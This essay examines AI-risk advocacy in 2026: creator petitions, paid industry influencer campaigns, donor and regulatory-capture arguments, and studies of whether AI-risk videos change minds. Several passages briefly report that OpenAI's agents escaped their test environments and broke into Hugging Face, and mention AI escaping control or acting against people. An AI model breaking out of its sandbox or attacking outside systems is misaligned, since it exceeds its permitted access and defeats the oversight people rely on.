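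Creators asked their followers to sign a two-sentence statement. Signatories warn that AI is advancing too fast for people to control and join many experts in asking countries to agree on a worldwide slowdown. They give an email address and a postal code, which the campaign uses to send each signature to the person's representative. The Center also promised to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels that autumn.

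The number that everybody repeated was the creators' combined total of more than 300 million subscribers. Diario TI points out that these aren't 300 million different people, and that subscribing to a channel doesn't mean agreeing with its owner. The total is also top-heavy. On the subscriber counts in Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, half of it comes from four channels:

| Channel | Subscribers |
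|---|---|
| Mark Rober | 83.1 million |
| Kurzgesagt | 25.6 million |
| Rebecca Zamolo | 23.3 million |
| Preston | 17.9 million |
| All four | 149.9 million |

Signatures would be a better measure than subscriptions, because people have to decide to sign. The Center gave the subscriber total in its press release five days after the launch, but not the number of signatures. If one in a thousand of the subscriptions reported in headlines led to a signature, the campaign would collect about 300,000, which would be respectable for a petition. Even a large total would need careful interpretation, since many fans of channels such as Preston's, which is mostly about video games, are too young to vote.

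### What the signatories want

Signing is easy partly because people can agree with the statement for very different reasons. Team Human quotes three creators at length. Joseph's Machines signed because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that July. Nikole wanted to protect the environment and was worried about critical thinking and creativity, and Jenny Hoyos wanted to fight misinformation. None of the three mentions extinction. The campaign's own list of dangers starts with fake content and copied artists and ends with extinction.

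Slowing the development of new models would help with some of these problems much more than others. It could give researchers more time to make sure agents stay inside their test environments. It would do much less about misinformation, because people can make convincing fakes with existing models. It might limit the energy that future data centers use, but existing ones would keep running.

The campaign says it demands "one thing", to slow down AI. It proposes to track the specialized chips that the most advanced systems need, as governments track the ingredients of nuclear weapons. Governments would restrict how and when companies build new AI, and an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency would check that countries complied. The campaign cites as precedents the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, the agreement that protected the ozone layer, and the eradication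 of smallpox.

However, the same page calls for a ban on building smarter-than-human AI until scientists agree it is safe and the public agrees to go ahead. That demand comes from the Statement on Superintelligence, hosted by the Future of Life Institute. The campaign cites a second declaration, Pacing the Frontier, which 1,386 employees of AI companies had signed by 6 October. Its signatories ask the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately moderating the pace of AI, which is much less than a ban. Diario TI notes that people can agree on the need for controls and still disagree about how strict they should be. A Team Human signature is therefore fair evidence that the signer wants a slowdown, but lawmakers shouldn't count it as support for a ban, since the two sentences people sign don't mention one.

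The Center also tried other ways to reach people through popular culture that autumn. It held a songwriting contest in Oakland about life with AI, with $25,000 in prizes. The winner, Sasha Allen, received $15,000 for a folk song about what people lose when machines take over making art. From 6 to 8 October, the Center co-hosted a retreat in Los Angeles for actors, creators, philanthropists and media executives. Its president, Devin Kim, said these projects were meant to give people "a stronger voice in shaping how AI is developed", since AI companies had faced no meaningful democratic input.

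### Paid posts from the other side

Supporters of the AI industry also paid creators. Build American AI is a nonprofit tied to Leading the Future, a political fundraising group backed by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Marketing agencies for its campaign reportedly offered creators $5,000 per video. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* summarizes a WIRED investigation, which found that creators first praised American AI in lifestyle posts about family routines or getting more done. The investigation found that the agencies later wanted creators to warn that Chinese progress in AI threatened American jobs, privacy and security.

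The agencies supplied suggested scripts in which a creator might talk about the race with China while cooking or looking after children. Some creators refused because they didn't want to turn this kind of post into political messaging. Others labeled their posts as ads but didn't make clear who had paid. A viewer who sees "ad" on a video about a mother's morning routine would be more likely to suspect a consumer brand than a group backed by technology investors.

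On 16 November 2026, the Midas Project, the watchdog where a reporter from the second Frame group was on a placement, described a larger and more secretive operation. In Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, Philip Dowdell reports that more than 80 influencers on X had probably been paid to share articles that mostly favored the AI industry. He found at least two dozen such campaigns over more than a year. Some promoted the sale of Nvidia's chips to China, and others attacked Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke" or argued against regulation. Only one of the posts he describes carried an ad label and named Build American AI.

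Dowdell traced the posts through their links. Clicking one sent the reader through a tracking address that recorded the influencer and campaign. Many of the links ended in a tag naming Urban Legend, a marketing firm that pays creators for each click or sign-up. Dowdell found the firm's terms in an archived copy of its software. One influencer who had shared more than a hundred such links was inviting others to sign up. Urban Legend declined to comment. According to Cybernews' *80+ influencers paid to promote Nvidia sales in China*, the influencers' new links started going through a different address the day after the watchdog contacted the firm.

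This is strong evidence that the influencers were working with Urban Legend, but weaker evidence about who hired the firm. Cybernews changes "likely paid" to "paid" in its headline and suggests that all 80 promoted Nvidia, though it later concedes that nothing conclusively links Nvidia to the campaigns. Three of the articles the influencers promoted were cautious about AI, so someone who shares the safety groups' concerns may have used the same undisclosed network, though on a much smaller scale.

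The posts also differed from a SciShow episode because an influencer on X who shares a link with a sentence of praise isn't giving an argument that anyone could check. The linked articles often had hidden sponsors of their own. Model Republic reports that one site ran an unsigned piece praising Nvidia's chip sales, and Urban Legend created its first link to it within two and a half hours of publication. ControlAI's payment to SciShow was public by December 2025, when the essayist criticized it, so viewers could at least argue about it.

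### Wealthy donors and regulatory capture

Critics on both sides say that rich people are buying public opinion. The Center for AI Safety has received money from Open Philanthropy, which is funded by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, according to a report quoted in an essay on fromjason.xyz. The essayist couldn't work out who funds ControlAI. The industry's campaigns are backed by Brockman, Andreessen and Horowitz. It is more useful to ask what donors would gain if people believed a message than how rich they are, because their wealth is weak evidence of whether the message is true.

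The industry's donors stand to gain from lighter regulation because it would help companies they run or have invested in. What the safety movement's donors stand to gain is less obvious. Moskovitz and another major donor, early Skype employee Jaan Tallinn, were early investors in Anthropic. The industry's political groups say that the people they call "doomers" are promoting rules that would favor Anthropic over its rivals. This is a charge of regulatory capture, in which companies steer regulation to serve their own interests.

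The essayist makes a version of the same charge from the left, saying that ControlAI is lobbying for AI licenses that would end the free, open models competing with Anthropic and OpenAI. The danger is real, because large companies can afford the lawyers a licensing system requires and volunteer projects can't. But that doesn't make ControlAI a propaganda arm of the industry. OpenAI's president was paying for a campaign against the kind of regulation OpenAI supposedly wanted, and ControlAI opposes superintelligence, which OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to build. Rules can help the biggest companies even if they weren't written for them, so it is better to judge each proposal by its likely effects. Team Human's chip controls, for example, would mainly restrict whoever has the most chips.

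By the autumn of 2026, the suspicion had a new basis. As a reason to sign, Team Human tells visitors that the heads of all four leading AI companies are publicly calling for a slowdown. Anyone worried about capture could see this as a reason not to sign, because companies that slow down together can spend less and worry less about one another. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported on a lawsuit that accused Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of breaking antitrust law by agreeing to make their products worse and improve them more slowly. Team Human argues that no company can stop alone, so governments should set the limits and check that companies follow them. Whether this would prevent an arrangement that mainly serves the companies depends on how independent the inspectors are.

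Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, rejects the idea that safety advocates are raising the alarm to help AI companies. But he sees "a real risk" that many advocates are too cozy with the companies and too reluctant to propose anything that would hurt those companies much. If he is right, the companies' influence would show more in the remedies advocates don't propose than in the warnings they give.

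David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's negative view of AI. This is unlikely to be the main explanation. If paid warnings about extinction had turned people against AI, extinction should rank near the top of their worries, but the Seismic Foundation found that it ranked at the bottom.

Merve Hickok, who runs the Center for AI & Digital Policy, a nonprofit concerned with fairness and accountability, objects to the money on both sides. She says it has polarized the field, so that policymakers now see AI safety as something to embrace or resist. She also says AI's effects on civil rights need more attention now. Team Human lists surveillance, scams and harm to children among AI's dangers, but its plan has no specific measures against them beyond slowing AI down.

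## Whether polished advocacy video persuades: the evidence by late 2026

By 2026, supporters and critics of the AI industry were both paying for videos on the assumption that videos change what people think and do. Some evidence supports this assumption, but most of it comes from experiments with news items and short texts rather than half-hour films.

A video can succeed by reaching people, helping them understand an argument, changing their minds, or getting them to act. Each is harder to measure than the one before, and none guarantees the next. People may watch a whole film and misunderstand it, understand it and disagree, or agree and still do nothing.

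| Available number | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Views, watch time, average view duration | Reach |
| Likes and comments | Whether viewers enjoyed the video or wanted to discuss it |
| New subscribers | A very small action |
| Survey answers right after viewing | Changed minds, at least for the moment |
| Emails to legislators, applications for courses | Action |
| National polls | What the public thinks, whatever the cause |

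Nothing in the table measures whether viewers understood the videos. Video makers could give a few hundred viewers a short quiz, but their evidence is mostly limited to comments, such as one from a forum member who couldn't follow the plot of AI in Context's third film.

### What an hour of watching is worth

80,000 Hours had no final measure of impact when Messinger reviewed its first two films in December 2025. As a stopgap, she guessed that an hour of video was worth between 1/300 and 1/3 of an hour of reading its website. Viewers are less likely than readers to be the people 80,000 Hours most wants to reach, and they probably engage less deeply, but most of them would not have found the organization otherwise.

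The *AI 2027* film was watched for 1.4 million hours, at a cost of 11 cents per hour. If an hour of watching is worth between 1/3 and 1/300 of an hour of reading, the range Messinger used, then the equivalent of an hour of reading cost between 33 cents and $33. Messinger wrote that even at 1/300, the cost was toward the low end for programs that 80,000 Hours considers worthwhile. The film therefore looks cost-effective across her whole range, provided that an hour of reading is worth as much as 80,000 Hours thinks.

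A staff member at Animal Charity Evaluators, which compares animal charities, asked Messinger what the team was evaluating for. She wrote that many people had watched a beautiful film, but that this "does not equal changing the path we're on". The team could count comments if it wanted public discussion, but it might need different films if it wanted viewers to contact politicians. Messinger agreed and hoped for more clarity within a quarter or two, but in spring 2026 the team was still looking for someone to help with viewer research.

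The film could be worth its cost even if almost nobody acted on it. If one view in 100,000 led to a new career in AI safety, its 8.9 million views would have produced 89 careers at about $1,800 each. At one in a million, there would be nine, at about $18,000 each. No ordinary opinion survey could detect effects this rare. To find them, 80,000 Hours would have to ask people who apply for its career advice how they heard of it.

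People's memories of how they found an organization are unreliable, but 80,000 Hours could have run an experiment, as video makers routinely do with thumbnails. It sent the film to a newsletter list of more than 500,000 people. If it had first sent the film to a random half of the list, it could have compared how many people in each half applied for career advice over the next month. If about 250 people in each half would normally apply, a difference of more than about 45 would be hard to explain by chance.

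### Emails to representatives

The clearest figures on whether viewers act come from Michaël Trazzi, who reported that a video by the YouTuber Siliconversations had led to at least 2,000 emails to political representatives from 80,000 views, or one for every 40 views. After talking to people at ControlAI, he said this was many more than the group had got from a video it made with Rational Animations, a much bigger channel. Trazzi attributed the difference to Siliconversations making the whole video about sending emails and repeatedly urging viewers to do it, rather than discussing AI risk in general and leaving a link.

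This is a remarkable response, and Trazzi's explanation makes sense. At the same rate, the *AI 2027* film would have produced more than 220,000 emails, but its makers suggested so many different actions that they could hardly have expected that. The emails are still weak evidence of persuasion, because many of the senders may have been worried already and only needed to be shown how to send one. It is also unclear whether the emails changed any legislator's position.

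### Surveys before and after a video

The Existential Risk Observatory has tested whether media coverage changes minds. It asked people to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years, showed them an article or video about AI, and asked again. It counted people as more aware if they added AI to the list or moved it higher. It also asked them to estimate the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century.

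In the Observatory's first study, 500 Americans and Dutch people each saw one of ten items. The videos included a compilation of Elon Musk's warnings and the YouTuber PewDiePie's *WE ARE ALL GOING TO D1E*. Depending on the item, between 26% and 64% of participants became more aware, and the average was 40%. Participants' average estimate of the chance of extinction rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and it rose 4.8 points more after videos than after articles.

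In April 2023, the Observatory repeated the test with 350 Americans and seven news items. The Economist's video did best, with 52% of participants becoming more aware, and two Fox News items did worst, at around 30%. Longer videos did slightly better than shorter ones, though there were too few videos to be sure.

These surveys show that people who have just seen something about AI and extinction are more likely to mention AI when asked about extinction, which is weaker than showing that they changed their minds. Participants could easily guess what answer the researchers expected, and some probably tried to give it. The scoring also counted only moves toward AI, so people who wrote two careless lists could raise the result but not lower it. The Observatory's surveys had no control group that answered the same questions before and after a video about something else, which would have shown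 how much of the change came from these causes.

The groups were also small, with 50 participants per item, so the difference between 52% for The Economist and 48% for CNN amounts to two people. They came from Prolific, a website where people take surveys for pay, so they had a reason to watch to the end. On YouTube, the average view covered only 29% of the *AI 2027* film.

The Observatory's founder later claimed that an average of 22% of the people who saw its media items, about 1.8 million people, had changed their minds persistently. Neither study measured long-term effects. In the first study, the Observatory wrote that earlier research had found about half of such effects persisting. Half of 40% is 20%, so the 22% was probably calculated in a similar way. Reaching 1.8 million also requires assuming that about 8 million people read or watched the items as attentively as paid participants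 did.

### Tests with a comparison group

Researchers usually separate a message's effect from the effect of taking a survey by assigning messages at random. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) used survey software to assign each AI expert one of four passages. Three were warnings about technology, including a vivid scenario of the near future, and the fourth was a WIRED article that mentions neither AGI nor existential risk. If readers of the WIRED article changed their answers as much as the others did, the warnings had no effect of their own.

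Such experiments also need enough people to distinguish a real effect from chance. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, a preregistered randomized trial, has a planned sample of 1,500, with 250 in each main group. Chance alone can easily produce a gap of up to 9 percentage points between two groups of that size, and up to 20 points between groups of 50, the size used in the Observatory's surveys.

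The results also depend heavily on how researchers ask the question. After Noah Wilson gave people a three-minute article explaining superintelligence, 52% had become moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, and 56% more supportive of federal regulation. Grace and Nathan Young asked Americans about written arguments for AI risk in what Grace called "a casual little survey" (*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, 2024). The average estimate of the risk rose by only 1.3%, according to PulseAugur's AI-written summary, *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*. When people also saw counterarguments, they lowered their estimates more often than they raised them. Whether they answered with a slider, buttons or a text box also affected the results.

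In Wilson's result, "moderately more concerned" could describe a change too small to show up in a percentage estimate, though it sounds much more impressive. The effect of counterarguments matters more for video makers, because a YouTube viewer who has just watched a warning about extinction may well next see a video of a computer scientist calling the idea nonsense. AI in Context's third film includes people who disagree with the book, so it might persuade fewer viewers at first than a one-sided film would. But its viewers might be less surprised by objections elsewhere, and so less likely to change their minds again.

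A common objection to videos about the risk of extinction from AI is that they distract people from problems AI is already causing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, found that stories about existential risk don't have this effect. The finding removes one reason not to make such videos, but it doesn't show that they persuade anyone to act.

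### Stories, documentaries and production quality

80,000 Hours relied on stories, but an experiment on climate change suggests their effects are limited. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) describes a randomized test in which American parents read AI-written letters presented as coming from the future. The letters made parents feel more empathy for people living in 2050, but had no detectable effect on support for climate policy or donations to related charities, even when personalized for the reader.

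The climate results apply only partly to AI. Many American parents had probably made up their minds about climate policy years earlier, while few people have firm views on superintelligence, so views on AI may be easier to change. A letter is also much shorter than a film. But the makers of AI risk videos often cite how strongly viewers felt, and the letter results show that people can feel more for a future generation without doing more for it.

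The evidence on documentaries is also mixed. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) credits several films with mobilizing the public, including *An Inconvenient Truth* (climate change) and *Blackfish* (captive orcas). These are among the best-known issue films ever made, so they are a poor guide to what a donor should expect from the next one. Animal advocates have had many documentaries to learn from, and some advocates, including a few funders, want more, based on experience or intuition. But the staff member at Animal Charity Evaluators said there was no clear evidence that documentaries are a cost-effective way to help animals. She added that some of the studies her organization had reviewed might date from a time when people watched films very differently.

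Video may be no more persuasive than text. *Let's Get Reel* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment in international relations that compared an AI-generated video with a long text, a long text with pictures, and a short text. The video affected policy preferences about as much as the plain long text and slightly less than the text with pictures, although the researchers had expected it to work best. All three had a larger effect than the short text, so time spent with the material may have mattered more than the format.

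This may not contradict the Observatory's finding that videos worked better than articles, because the Observatory's videos and articles differed in content as well as form. The newer experiment is better evidence about video as such, though an AI-generated clip is a poor substitute for a professionally made film. The experiment also leaves out the best reason to make videos, that millions of people choose to watch them. A film that persuades no better than an article could still change more minds if fifty times as many people finish it.

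Polish can bring viewers back, and it may also make a new channel look trustworthy. One commenter on an AI in Context film called it "Leagues beyond everyone else in production value" and subscribed. But according to 80,000 Hours, people like to guess that Floyd or the *AI 2027* film is AI-generated because they look too perfect, though this may be mostly a joke. Viewers who notice that a video was expensive may also wonder who paid for it.

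Knowing who paid for a video could weaken its effect. In the Observatory's second study, people tended to change their answers more after items from sources they trusted. More than 80% had at least some trust in The Economist, CNBC, CNN and Time, compared with about 58% for Fox News. The items also differed in other ways, so trust may not be the cause. A better test would be to show the SciShow episode to two randomly assigned groups and tell only one beforehand that ControlAI had paid for it. This would also show how much it matters when disclosures are missing, which worries Hossenfelder and others.

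Any effect may also fade quickly. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) describes a video that moved opinion on an immigration proposal by 16 percentage points immediately after viewing. The researchers asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of this effect would remain a day later if the video ran as an unskippable YouTube ad in a real campaign. To explain the question, they gave examples ranging from all 16 points to 0.16 points. The need to ask experts, with examples this far apart, suggests that an effect measured right after viewing is not a good guide to a lasting one.

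### Whether fear moves people or numbs them

Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work at the Seismic Foundation, think warning the public about extinction is the wrong approach, for three psychological reasons. When people are reminded of their own death, they become defensive and cling to what they already believe. People also underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario such as *AI 2027*, in which AI speeds up its own development, feels unrealistic to them. And they engage most with dangers they can connect to their own lives, but nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

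An October 2025 survey tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Jobs ranked first and children second. Existential risk ranked last overall, and last or second to last in most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

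This supports Seismic's earlier finding that existential risk worried people less than other AI concerns. But the method only ranks messages against one another, so one would come last even if they all worked. Trippenbach and colleagues also report that in various polls, including Seismic's own, about 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI. In Seismic's survey of five countries, 57% were concerned about jobs and 60% about relationships. Losing control of AI ranks as high as these other concerns unless people have to choose between them, in which case it drops to the bottom.

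The message people pick in a test is also a poor measure of whether they will act. People in Seismic's focus groups cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw them as a political matter, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The theme that did best in the test may therefore not get the most people to write to their representatives. A single sentence about extinction is also very different from a film that spends half an hour explaining how it might happen.

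Some evidence counts against the claim that fear numbs people. Of the seven items in the Observatory's second study, Eliezer Yudkowsky's Time article calling for AI development to be shut down raised people's estimates of the chance of extinction the most, by 11 points. It was also among the bleakest. Another Time article, co-written by the Observatory's founder, raised them by only about 4 points. Each article had only 50 readers, so the gap could be partly chance. But Yudkowsky's readers did not show the outright rejection that Trippenbach and colleagues would predict, at least not within a few minutes.

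An Oxford master's dissertation that studied 1,200 Americans found that fear and a credible message did most to raise people's sense of risk, and that fear was a major driver of support for a pause. Support for regulation seemed to depend even more on convincing people that the rules would work. Both hope and fear made people want to read and talk about the subject. By this account, a film that terrifies viewers and then offers a vague list of links leaves out much of what they need to support a policy.

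The order of a message's points may matter too. In July and August 2026, Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) tested warnings about AI on focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who used dials to record their reactions. The most effective story, which worked with all four groups, started with current problems such as jobs, data centers and harm to children. It then moved to the escape of OpenAI's agents and their attack on Hugging Face, future dangers including AI acting against people on its own, and finally what governments could do.

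Focus groups are small, and Engagious looked for a message that people liked rather than for lasting changes in opinion. But its result could help reconcile Seismic's findings with the success of AI in Context. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that people judge a danger by how easily an example comes to mind. Hardly anybody could think of a real case of AI escaping human control in October 2025, but people could after July 2026, which may have made warnings about losing control much easier to believe.

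### Who chooses to watch

Experiments measure how a video affects people assigned to watch it, but YouTube viewers choose what they watch. Those who choose a video about AI risk may already be worried, so it would change few minds. They may also be more open to the argument than a random person, so experiments would underestimate its effect.

A public event at Harvard in March 2026 shows how unusual a self-selected audience can be. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) covers 89 people who answered a survey before and after a discussion of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate afterward was a 70% chance of extinction or a similar disaster if AI development went ahead unimpeded. In the Observatory's first study, the average was 20% even after people had seen a warning. The questions differed, but probably not enough to explain the gap.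 The event had no control group, and people who left early or skipped the second survey may have been the least convinced.

A YouTube film with millions of views reaches far beyond the kind of people who attend talks at Harvard, but AI risk is still a small part of what people see about AI. Free Systems' *Memes > Doom* collected about 25,000 videos about AI from 2026 on YouTube and TikTok, with more than two billion views. Videos that embraced AI outnumbered critical ones three to one, and existential risk videos drew 8% of the views of critical videos. If the three-to-one ratio also holds for views, existential risk accounts for about 2% of the total, or 40 million views. Far more people watched AI-generated memes. The largest group of critical videos was about AI stealing from artists.

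### The rise in concern in 2026

Public concern rose while the channels were growing. Since December 2022, the Existential Risk Observatory has repeatedly asked Americans to name the three most likely causes of human extinction, most recently in samples of 300. This table shows how many named AI unprompted.

| Survey | Named AI | Some events since the previous survey |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% | |
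| April 2023 | 12% | ChatGPT becomes widely known |
| April 2024 | 15% | The Statement on AI Risk |
| December 2025 | 24% | The first AI in Context films, Species' biggest videos, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* |
| Later in 2026 | 34% | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face |

The latest rise is too large to be a sampling accident, but the samples are small, so the true increase could be anywhere from 3 to 17 points. In *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, Otto, the Observatory's founder, calls the method rough and says some participants did not take every question seriously. People who take surveys on Prolific also spend a lot of time online, so they may have seen more videos about AI than other Americans.

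Awareness rose by 9 points between April 2024 and December 2025, the period in which the first big films came out, but the *AI 2027* film can explain only a small part of that rise. Nine percent of American adults is about 24 million people, and the film had 8.9 million views worldwide. If every view had come from a different American adult who had never thought of AI as a cause of extinction, and all of them had changed their minds, the film would explain a little over 3 points. Its actual contribution must have been much smaller, since many viewers live elsewhere, some watched twice and many were already worried.

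The films explain even less of the later rise, a further 10 points or about 26 million adults. AI in Context's three films together gained roughly 2.5 million views from late December 2025 to May 2026. Other channels and creators added many more, as did films from outside the field's usual circles. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the trailer for *The AI Doc*, a documentary featuring Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade, had 5.8 million YouTube views by April. Still, the Observatory thinks the likely causes are faster progress in AI and what it calls the "rogue AI summer", along with news coverage of both.

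Polls from that autumn support the same conclusion. In his newsletter, thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz relays figures from the pollster David Shor showing that the importance voters gave to AI had risen as much in one week as in the previous year. Mowshowitz attributes the rise to the Hugging Face attack and then the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who left in September with a public warning about the danger to humanity. A resignation that dominates the news can produce a jump within one week, which a channel that publishes a film every few months would struggle to do.

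In Shor's figures, 64% of voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival, but AI ranked only 22nd of 39 issues in importance, about level with crime. If these figures are right, campaigners need to persuade voters that AI matters more than the 21 issues ranked above it, because a film that only argues AI could be dangerous would tell most viewers something they already believe.

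The effects of news and video are also hard to separate because news prompts new videos, which also spread the news. The Hugging Face attack led 80,000 Hours to release its monologues. Some people looked for videos because they were already worried, while others heard the news from a video. Asking voters whether they had watched AI risk videos would not establish whether the worry or the viewing came first.

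The channels may also have helped by shaping how viewers understood the attack, an effect that polls taken afterward can't show. The *AI 2027* film might have led people to see the break-in as an early case of AI escaping control rather than an ordinary hack. Representative Greg Casar became convinced of the danger by reading *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Mowshowitz thinks the book prepared him and others to respond to the attack and to Coxon's resignation. A film plausibly did the same for some of its viewers, but researchers would have needed to survey them before July 2026 to find out.
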